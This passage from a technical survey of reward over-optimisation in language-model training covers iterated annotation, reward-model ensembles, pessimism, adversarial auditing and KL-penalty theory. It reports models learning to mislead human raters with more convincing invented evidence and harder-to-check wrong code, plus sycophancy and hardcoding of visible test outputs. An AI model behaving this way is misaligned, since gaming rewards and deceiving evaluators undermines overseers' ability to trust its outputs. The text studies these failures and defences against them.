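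Their remedy, RIVAL, updates both models in turn. The current translator produces new weak translations, and the developers discard those that are already very similar to the strong ones. They refit the reward model on the remaining pairs, together with some from earlier rounds, and then train the translator on the new reward. If $r$ is the reward model and $\pi$ the translator, the objective is

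$$\min_r\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_\pi)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{strong}})\big]$$

The translator's updates raise the scores of its own outputs $y_\pi$, while the reward model's updates widen the gap between these scores and those of the strong translations. The formal version also limits the KL divergence from a reference model, but Li and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their experiments.

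The idea resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator competes with a discriminator trained to tell the generator's outputs from real examples. Pang and colleagues had earlier proposed adding a discriminator to reward training, so that the generator would also have to produce text indistinguishable from the references. They expected the discriminator to catch only easily recognised bad outputs, and they warned that high-quality text generators are hard to train this way. In RIVAL, the discriminator provides the reward instead of supplementing a learned one.

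The table shows the results for subtitles. GPT-4o scored accuracy from 1 to 4.

| Translator | Accuracy (GPT-4o) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4o | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The second round scored higher than imitation on both measures. In the third, the CometKiwi score rose slightly while the GPT-4o score fell. Li and colleagues conclude that comparing strong and weak translations is not enough to guide training reliably, because a translator can change in so many ways.

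For stability, the reward model was given a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score. This ties the translator to the wording of the references without needing a reference for each new translation. Training this output on the absolute error instead of the squared error cut the average error in the BLEU prediction from 0.93 to 0.19. It also raised accuracy in telling strong translations from weak ones, from 97.0% to 99.5%.

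They tested the BLEU output on standard Chinese-English data. For translation into Chinese, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over three rounds without the BLEU output and rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with it. This is unsurprising, as the reward model had learned to predict BLEU. CometKiwi is a fairer test because it was not part of the reward. Its scores after three rounds differed little, at 71.9 without the BLEU output and 72.6 with it, while training by imitation gave 71.4. For translation into English, CometKiwi was 73.3 without the BLEU output, 73.6 with it and 71.9 for training by imitation.

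RIVAL also did less damage than imitation training to languages outside its training data. On English-German translation, CometKiwi fell from 71.5 to 67.9 after imitation training, to 68.7 after three rounds of RIVAL with the BLEU output, and to 69.8 without that output. The extra stability that the BLEU output gave in Chinese therefore came with a larger drop in German.

These results show that refreshing the reward model can turn a failed training run into a useful one, but they are weaker evidence that the translations are good. Li and colleagues did not test the BLEU output on subtitles, where the third round had gone wrong. GPT-4o wrote the strong subtitle translations and also judged the results, using its own version as the reference, so some translations may have scored higher because they resembled GPT-4o's. This is less worrying because three human annotators gave average scores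 close to GPT-4o's.

Labels based on who wrote a translation can also be wrong. If the smaller model translates a sentence better than GPT-4o, RIVAL still treats the smaller model's version as the worse one. Such errors should be rare at first and become more common as the smaller model improves. Human raters would avoid this mistake, but they have other problems.

### Expensive, biased and mistaken raters

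Pang and colleagues consider iterated annotation effective if there is enough money for good ratings and enough rounds. Rating translations requires bilingual raters and sometimes professional translators. When they built MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues had direct assessments for nearly 50 language pairs but professional MQM annotations for only a few. A developer working on a less common language may struggle to get one round of expert ratings, let alone several.

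More ratings also don't help if the raters share a bias. Pang and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that training on human feedback may amplify one-sided views, for example on political issues, and attributed this to the choice of annotators. Raters may likewise prefer certain varieties of a language, even where the variety has nothing to do with quality. If developers return to the same group of raters in every round, the new ratings will probably contain the same bias.

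Raters can also misjudge what they see. In 2022, Pang and colleagues mentioned a robotics case in which a machine learned to fool its human evaluators, but they thought it unclear what the equivalent would be in text generation. Two years later, Wen and colleagues found an equivalent in question answering and programming.

For each question, a model chose between two answers about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The raters did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after reward training.

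Reward training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong outputs on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
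| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first of these rewards, raters misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than guessing between two options. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change, since the raters used the full three minutes for the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training.

The trained model still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters look for first. They often passed every test the raters wrote, whereas wrong programs written before this training typically failed the first one.

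This is a serious problem for iterated annotation, which relies on raters to mark down the generator's newest mistakes. If they approve a mistake, refitting the reward model makes the mistake harder to remove. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues could not show this because it defined the simulated rater's score as the true reward. Wen and colleagues collected ratings after only one round of training, so their work doesn't show how quickly the problem would grow.

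Giving raters more time might help, although it would raise the cost. The first reward in the table was based on ratings from people with no time limit, and the trained model still misled the new raters. But the earlier raters had judged arguments written by humans and GPT-4. If people had also rated the trained model's arguments without a time limit, they might have caught what the three-minute raters missed.

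It is also unclear how far the result applies to translation. Raters who know both languages would be unlikely to miss a sentence about people who "conduct the evidence". Fluent additions like those in the subtitle experiment are easier to overlook, especially for raters who read only the translation.

Data repair may also become the game of whack-a-mole that Pang and colleagues described. The next round of ratings might deal with each new flaw, but in the simulation each round brought less improvement than the last, and human raters correct only the mistakes they notice. The flaws that survive several rounds are therefore likely to be those people find hardest to see.

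## Building a reward model that is harder to exploit

Reward training keeps producing text unlike the rated examples, so some researchers conclude that the ratings will always be incomplete. They argue that the reward model should at least indicate where its scores are unreliable, or be designed so that it cannot base them on irrelevant features.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give some of the best evidence for this view in *Helping or Herding?*. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same data, changing only the random seeds. The largest summarisation models agreed with 71.4% of human choices on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top choices differed more than half the time. The human ratings did not fully determine which summary was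 best, so each model's choice depended partly on its random seeds. Comparing several models reveals this dependence, which an accuracy score does not show.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models for the same task whose scores developers combine. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ of one output:

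$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i\qquad R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The last formula subtracts a multiple of the variance, so it lowers the reward when the models' scores differ. The table shows what each formula gives for invented scores from three reward models, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Translation | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
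|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Full of stray ellipses | 4.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| Fluent, with an invented clause | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

Only one of the three models gives the translation with the ellipses a low score. That translation still ranks above the good one under the mean, but below it under the minimum and the variance penalty. All three models overrate the translation with the invented clause, so it ranks first under every formula.

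The scores must also be on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so one reward model may score every answer to a question five points higher than another does. The minimum would then always come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each rated pair towards zero.

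Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models with a simulated rater of the kind that Wolf and colleagues later used, both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, they found no over-optimisation when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised variance among its scores. Using the mean score led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

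Over-optimisation was harder to remove in reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update. Taking the minimum score across the reward models or penalising the variance of their scores reduced over-optimisation, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, removing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the true reward.

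Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a simulated rater, and their conclusion was less favourable. Ensembles still helped. In best-of-N summarisation, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model and 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining. The figure was 90% when each member came from its own pretraining run. But reinforcement learning still found errors common to all five members:

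- About 8% of the rated answers to general requests were in list format. After training with the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source also doubled.
- When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, much like the two-token summaries in the AgreeSum experiment.

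Both papers found that ensembles help and that they are not enough alone in reinforcement learning, although the titles suggest a disagreement. The errors in the simulated labels were random, so the ensemble members had no common bias to learn. Human raters, however, slightly preferred longer summaries, and every member learned this preference. The lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

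Running five reward models is also expensive. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a cheaper version, a single model with three output layers, which did about as well as three separate models. WARM, a method by Ramé and colleagues (2024), averages the models' weights instead of their scores:

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging is meant to preserve what the models have in common and weaken what only one of them has learned. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents a later merged reward model, credits weight averaging with better reliability on unfamiliar text. However, the method makes sense only for models that start from the same pretrained weights, which rules out the more varied ensembles that worked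 best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

Later tests of ensembles have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the variance penalty as a baseline with four summarisation models. It did worse than ordinary training on a single reward model in all four cases. In one, its win rate was 6.1% against 21.0%. The test was hard for the ensemble because its three members were kept small to match the single model's total size, but using larger members did not improve the 6.1% win rate.

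### Pessimism

Using the lowest score in an ensemble is a form of pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning. An offline system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try new actions, so it should assume the worst about actions missing from the records.

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a well-known example. Its central quantity, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total future reward after action $a$ in situation $s$. For a text generator, $s$ is the input plus the words written so far, and $a$ is the next token. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the highest estimate for the next situation. That highest estimate is often too high, especially for an action that never occurs in the records, and no new experience corrects the error. Later updates carry it back to earlier situations.

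The conservative version adds a penalty to the usual training loss, where $a_D$ is the recorded action:

$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_D)\Big]$$

Suppose the only possible tokens are an unrecorded ellipsis with an estimate of 5 and a recorded noun with an estimate of 3. Before the learning rate is applied, the gradient of this penalty lowers the ellipsis's estimate by $0.88\alpha$ and raises the noun's by the same amount. The ordinary loss counteracts changes that make the estimates fit the recorded rewards badly, and training settles where the penalty and the loss balance.

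$\alpha$ is hard to choose. If it is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the system treats every unrecorded action as bad and does little more than imitate the data. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much the records cover. Coverage is especially thin for text, because the records contain only one or a few of the tens of thousands of tokens that could come next. Developers also can't check the value from the records alone, because they need to judge the quality of the resulting text.

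Pessimism can also be too uniform. Ono and colleagues analysed training against the worst reward model within some distance of the learned one. With a linear output layer, this adds the same correction to the update whether or not a particular output's score is reliable.

### Testing each score separately

Ono and colleagues' SignCert-PO applies the pessimism to each output separately. It uses a version of GRPO, so whether an update makes an output more or less likely depends on the sign of the output's advantage $A_j$, which is its score minus the group average. SignCert-PO reduces the influence of outputs whose advantage would change sign if the reward model changed slightly.

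Most reward models end in a linear layer called the reward head. It computes the score as $r=w^\top h+b$, where $h$ is a vector of features that the model has extracted from the text and $w$ contains their weights. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector, the smallest change in $w$ that brings output $j$ to the point of switching sign is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

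Training multiplies each output's advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed error in the weights. Suppose two outputs both have an advantage of 0.5. The first is at distance 1 from the average features, which gives $\Delta_j=0.5$, and the second is at distance 5, which gives $\Delta_j=0.1$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training reinforces the first output less than usual and makes the second less likely.

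An unusual output thus needs a larger lead before training reinforces it. Developers set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch gets a negative multiplier. In one experiment the share was 40%, so training pushed those outputs in the opposite direction from the one their scores implied.

SignCert-PO needs the reward head's weights and the features of the current outputs, but no second reward model, rating data or list of biases. To test it, Ono and colleagues used a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge of true reward. The table shows the percentage of the generator's outputs that this judge preferred to a reference text.

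| Task and generator | Starting model | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

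SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In instruction following, ordinary training made both generators worse than they were before training, while SignCert-PO improved them. But its results collapsed when the KL penalty was very small. Ono and colleagues also used the judge's verdicts to choose every method's hyperparameters, so a developer without a reliable judge would need another way to choose them.

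The method also detects only fragile errors. If a reward model strongly overrates a pattern, outputs containing it score far above the others, and the sign of their advantage is hard to reverse. The ellipses in the translation experiment by Pang and colleagues received nearly the maximum score, so the method might well have treated those scores as reliable.

### Keeping irrelevant features out of the score

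Another approach is to try to keep the reward model from using the wrong features. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) does this for length. Unlike counterfactual pairs, which change the rating data, ODIN changes the structure of the reward model by giving it two heads on the same features. Training fits the sum of their scores to human preferences, while pushing one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the generator on the other head's score.

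Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, ran ODIN as a baseline for summarisation. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, ordinary PPO increased the average length from 142 to 341 tokens. With ODIN, the average was 192 tokens, and the summaries overlapped with the references about as much as before. ODIN can only correct for features that have been measured. Length is easy to measure because a program can count tokens, but unjustified confidence is much harder.

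InfoRM, by Miao and colleagues (2024), doesn't need the feature's name. It passes the text through an information bottleneck, a compressed representation $Z$ that should retain what predicts human preferences and little else. In simplified form, training maximises

$$I(Z;\text{preference})-\gamma\,I(Z;\text{text})$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the compression. In the same summarisation test, InfoRM kept the average length to 206 tokens.

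A bottleneck can discard only information that doesn't help predict the ratings. In the second Sudoku experiment, whether the last row had a repeated digit predicted the label almost perfectly, and recording it takes only one bit. Strong compression would probably have kept that feature and discarded the rest of the grid.

Reward reshaping leaves the reward model as it is and changes how much a high score is worth. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the reshaped reward should be bounded and centred, with diminishing returns at high values. One simple choice compares the score with that of a reference answer:

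$$r'(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

An answer gains 0.23 by improving from level with the reference to one point ahead, but only 0.01 by improving from four points ahead to five. This leaves little incentive to push one exploitable feature to an extreme. A hard cap has a similar effect because all scores above it count the same.

Reshaping doesn't change which answers rank higher, however. The function above always rises with the original score, so best-of-N sampling would choose the same output with or without it. A cap can't separate good from bad among high-scoring answers either. Beigi and colleagues found 2 genuine solutions and 303 exploits among programming answers with rewards above 0.85.

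### Training against an attacker

Developers use adversarial training to find a reward model's errors before the generator does. Adv-RM, by Bukharin and colleagues (2025), trains an attacking generator to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not. The developers add these answers to the training data as bad examples and refit the reward model. The method requires at least two reward models but no list of biases. Because it relies on disagreement between reward models, it misses errors that they all make.

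Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), proposed by Beigi and colleagues, searches for exploits in a single, fixed reward model. A model called the Hacker learns to write answers that earn high rewards. The Auditor, a small classifier, reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. The Hacker earns additional reward when the Auditor classifies its answer as genuine, so the two improve against each other.

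The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred answers from the rating data, checked against a task-specific measure of correctness, serve as genuine ones. Many of the Hacker's answers may be perfectly good, so Beigi and colleagues select suspicious ones with a formula:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. $C$ is the cosine similarity in feature space between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4. Then $G=2$. If $C=0.9$, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same way as the preferred answer does, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C=0.1$, $S$ is 1.8 and the answer is probably an exploit.

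In the second stage, an ordinary generator trains on the reward multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ is usually 2. In one test, the average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits with almost the same original reward. With these averages and $\gamma = 2$, a genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%. The original rewards must be positive, because multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

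Beigi and colleagues tested ARA with three generators and three kinds of gaming. Besides length, they measured sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming, such as hardcoding the expected outputs of visible tests. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. All values are percentages except the helpfulness score.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programs that pass hidden tests |
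|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| ODIN | 48.4 | 67.2 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| InfoRM | 43.7 | 65.2 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Ensemble (mean) | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Reward model refitted on the Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| ARA | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

ARA also kept summaries to 157 tokens, the shortest of any defence. The other defences reduced gaming but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Refitting the reward model on the Hacker's answers worked less well than using the Auditor, which suggests the Auditor adds something beyond the new examples. The gains are large, but Beigi and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and independent groups may get better results from those methods.

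How exploits are selected may also become a problem. Using $G$ alone worked almost as well as the full formula, with sycophancy at 38.1% and code gaming at 21.7%. Most of the signal therefore came from answers that scored far above the ones people preferred. A generator that writes better answers than any in the rating data would also score this high, so the Auditor might learn to treat its best answers as gaming.

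### Editing out known biases

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start from examples of known exploits and edit the reward head directly. They wrote pairs of answers to legal and compliance questions, where one answer is sound and the other has a specific flaw, such as a fabricated authority or a missing caveat. For each flaw, they take the pairs in which the reward model prefers the bad answer and average the differences between the feature vectors. The result is a direction in feature space that goes with that flaw. If $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by several such directions, the new weights are

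$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw$$

For example, suppose the weights are $(2,1)$ and the flaw corresponds to the second feature. With $\alpha=1$ the new weights are $(2,0)$, and the feature no longer affects the score. With $\alpha=1.25$ they are $(2,-0.25)$, so the feature lowers the score. Liu and colleagues selected values of $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models, so the edited models penalise these features instead of ignoring them. This could also lower the scores of good answers that have them.

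The edit requires access to the reward model's features and roughly 20 labeled pairs per flaw, but no retraining. For each model, Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four flaws in the legal data that the model handled worst. They compared HARVE with fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with general preference data. The table shows the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the sound answer, averaged over the eight models.

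| Reward model | Targeted flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% |

These averages come from the results for the individual models and imply a gain of 24 points on the targeted flaws, although the paper's text gives 21. Liu and colleagues also write that HARVE improved all eight models on the other flaws, but their results show a decline for three. They did not train a generator on the edited reward models, so it is unknown whether the improvement would last under optimisation.

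HARVE's gain on flaws outside the target set was only one point, smaller than the gain from fine-tuning. This seriously limits it as a defence against reward gaming, because training can exploit whichever errors remain. ODIN has the same limit because it targets only length.

ARA depends less on a list, but its Auditor also had trouble with unfamiliar exploits. Beigi and colleagues scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length bias scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when it was trained on either of these and tested on code gaming, or the reverse.

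Wang and colleagues compare new exploits to software vulnerabilities that developers don't yet know about. A filter built from past exploits can catch those and still miss new ones. They recommend training models to keep generating new attacks. But someone still has to recognise which of the attacker's high-scoring answers are bad, and a more inventive attacker doesn't solve that problem for flaws that raters can't see.

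## Keeping the generator close to its starting model and controlling its distribution

Even a well-built reward model will overrate some text, and training moves the generator towards that text. A third group of remedies limits how far the generator can move from its starting model. Pang and colleagues point out that a learned reward reliably improves a generator only while its outputs resemble the rated examples. In their third Sudoku experiment, for example, the classifier was reliable only on grids that ended like its training examples. If the generator keeps to text like the rated examples, the reward model is less likely to make large errors, and developers don't need to know in advance what those errors are. This works best if the rated texts came from the starting model or from similar systems.

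Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another reason to keep the generator close to its starting model, which applies even when the reward model is perfect. If training only maximises the average score, the best possible generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. For example, a model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time. They call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation and dialogue.

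Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that a full range of outputs is useful even when a translator needs only the single best translation, because the range also provides a measure of the generator's uncertainty. They add that a model's most probable translation is often poor, and that methods which compare many candidates do better.

### Mixing in likelihood training

The oldest form of restraint keeps some imitation in the training. Likelihood training raises the probability of a reference text, and developers can add it to the reward objective with a weight $\alpha$:

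$$J_{\text{mix}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

If the reward model overrates ellipses, the first term makes translations with ellipses more likely. The second term raises the probability of the reference's word at each position, which lowers the probability of everything else there, including an ellipsis. The balance depends on $\alpha$. Pang and colleagues trace this combination to Wu and colleagues (2016). Others alternate the two kinds of update, as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiating agents.

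Mixing requires reference texts, and its likelihood term trains the generator only on continuing human text, so it gives no direct signal about what should follow an odd opening the generator wrote itself. The KL penalty has neither limitation, because it compares the new and old models' probabilities on the generator's own outputs.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty is usually described as a leash, but its effect can be worked out exactly. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof. For an input $x$, define a new distribution by multiplying the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

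$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now substitute this for the reward in the penalised objective. The terms with $\pi_0$ cancel, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

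The first term on the right doesn't depend on the generator. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Maximising a KL-penalised reward therefore means making the generator match a particular target distribution as closely as possible.

Suppose the starting model writes good text with probability 0.999 and gamed text with probability 0.001. The reward model scores the good text 0.6 and overrates the gamed text at 1.0. The optimal model's odds of writing gamed text are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(1.0-0.6)/\beta}$.

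| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Gamed share of the optimum | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.7% | 0.603 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5% | 0.621 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 75% | 0.900 |
| 0.02 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 1.000 |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 does fairly little harm, but halving it again, to 0.05, makes most of the output gamed text. A developer who chose $\beta$ by the proxy reward would choose the worst value in the table. No value of $\beta$ brings the share of gamed text below its level in the starting model, because gamed text scores higher.

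The starting probability matters much less than the reward gap. If gamed text were ten times rarer at the start, its share at $\beta=0.05$ would still be 23%. Doubling the reward gap from 0.4 to 0.8 would have the same effect as halving $\beta$.

The formula also shows that $\beta$ can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters. Pang and colleagues used 0.1 in the translation runs whose outputs filled up with ellipses, and they mention that Bai and colleagues used 0.001 for AI assistants. The smaller coefficient does not necessarily mean a weaker penalty, since a reward model with a wider range of scores needs a larger coefficient for the same restraint.

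### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the optimum as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The starting model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the target $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

The Bayesian reading is literal when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose $r$ is the log of a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the target is the starting model's distribution conditional on the reply being inoffensive. If two replies are equally likely under the starting model and have estimates of 0.9 and 0.3, the update makes the first three times as likely as the second.

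With $\beta=0.1$, the same estimates count ten times, and the ratio becomes $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. This would be reasonable if ten independent classifiers had each given those estimates. But there is only one classifier, so any mistake it makes also counts ten times. Conversely, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the reward.

On this view, training can go wrong because the target is bad or because training fails to reach it. In the example with $\beta=0.05$, 75% of the target is gamed text, so a better training algorithm would only match that target more closely. Korbak, Perez and Buckley go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They write that maximising reward without a divergence penalty leads to collapse, and that methods that minimise a divergence work well without being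 equivalent to reinforcement learning.

They acknowledge that the theory has limits. It takes the reward model as given, even though generators can exploit the model's errors, and it offers little help in choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The mathematics remains sound, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states instead of a single text.

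### Properties that no single output has

Some defects show up only across many outputs. A generator whose biographies are about men 93% of the time has a problem, but raters who judge one text at a time have no reason to mark any of those biographies down.

Suppose developers try to correct the imbalance by adding a bonus $c$ for each biography of a woman. Without a penalty, the average bonus rises with the share of women, so the optimum is 100%. With a KL penalty, the bonus multiplies the odds that a biography is about a woman by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the final share depends on where the model started. A factor of 12.5 raises a starting share of 7.4% to 50%, but it raises a starting share of 30% to 84%.

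A fixed score for each output can raise or lower the share of outputs with a given feature, but it can't specify what that share should be. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues therefore say that reward maximisation cannot define such constraints. Developers could still reach a 50% share with a per-output bonus if they knew the right size for their model, and the method described next effectively calculates that bonus.

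### Distributional control, step by step

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) derive the target distribution from the properties they want the text to have. Their method, generation with distributional control, has four steps.

Each constraint pairs a feature $\phi_i(y)$, which a program can compute for any text, with a desired average $\bar\mu_i$. A pointwise constraint applies to every output. For example, if $\phi_1$ is 1 for texts about sport and 0 for others, an average of 1.0 requires every text to be about sport. A distributional constraint applies to the outputs as a whole. If $\phi_2$ is 1 for texts that mention a woman and 0 for others, an average of 0.5 requires half of the texts to mention one.

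**Derive the target.** Many distributions satisfy the constraints, including some that repeat two sentences forever. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. It is unique, and it has the form

$$p(y)\propto P(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big)$$

$P$ is an energy-based model: it gives each text a positive score, but the scores don't sum to one. It has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum, with $\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i$ in place of $r/\beta$. If all the constraints are distributional, finite weights can usually satisfy them exactly. If they are all pointwise, the target gives zero probability to every text that fails one and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

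To fit the weights, the developers sample texts from the starting model and give each a weight of $e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(y)}$. They then adjust $\lambda$ until the weighted averages of the features are close to the desired ones. Suppose 74 of 1,000 sampled biographies are about women and the target is half. The 74 must have the same total weight as the other 926, so each counts about 12.5 times as much, and $\lambda=\log 12.5\approx 2.53$.

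**Train a generator towards the target.** $P$ can score a finished text but can't write one word by word. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train an ordinary generator with distributional policy gradients (DPG), a method from Parshakova and colleagues (2019). With a baseline of 1, which corresponds to an addition by Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, the update has the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

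This resembles the policy gradient with $p/\pi_\theta$ as the reward, but unlike an ordinary reward, this ratio falls as the generator becomes more likely to produce the text. Suppose the target probability of a text is 0.02. When the generator produces it with probability 0.01, the bracket is +1 and training makes the text more likely. At 0.02 the bracket is zero, and at 0.04 it is −0.5, so training makes the text less likely.

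In Khalifa and colleagues' version, the samples first come from an unchanged copy of the starting model. The trained generator replaces this copy whenever it gets closer to the target, which speeds up learning for rare features.

### The biography experiment

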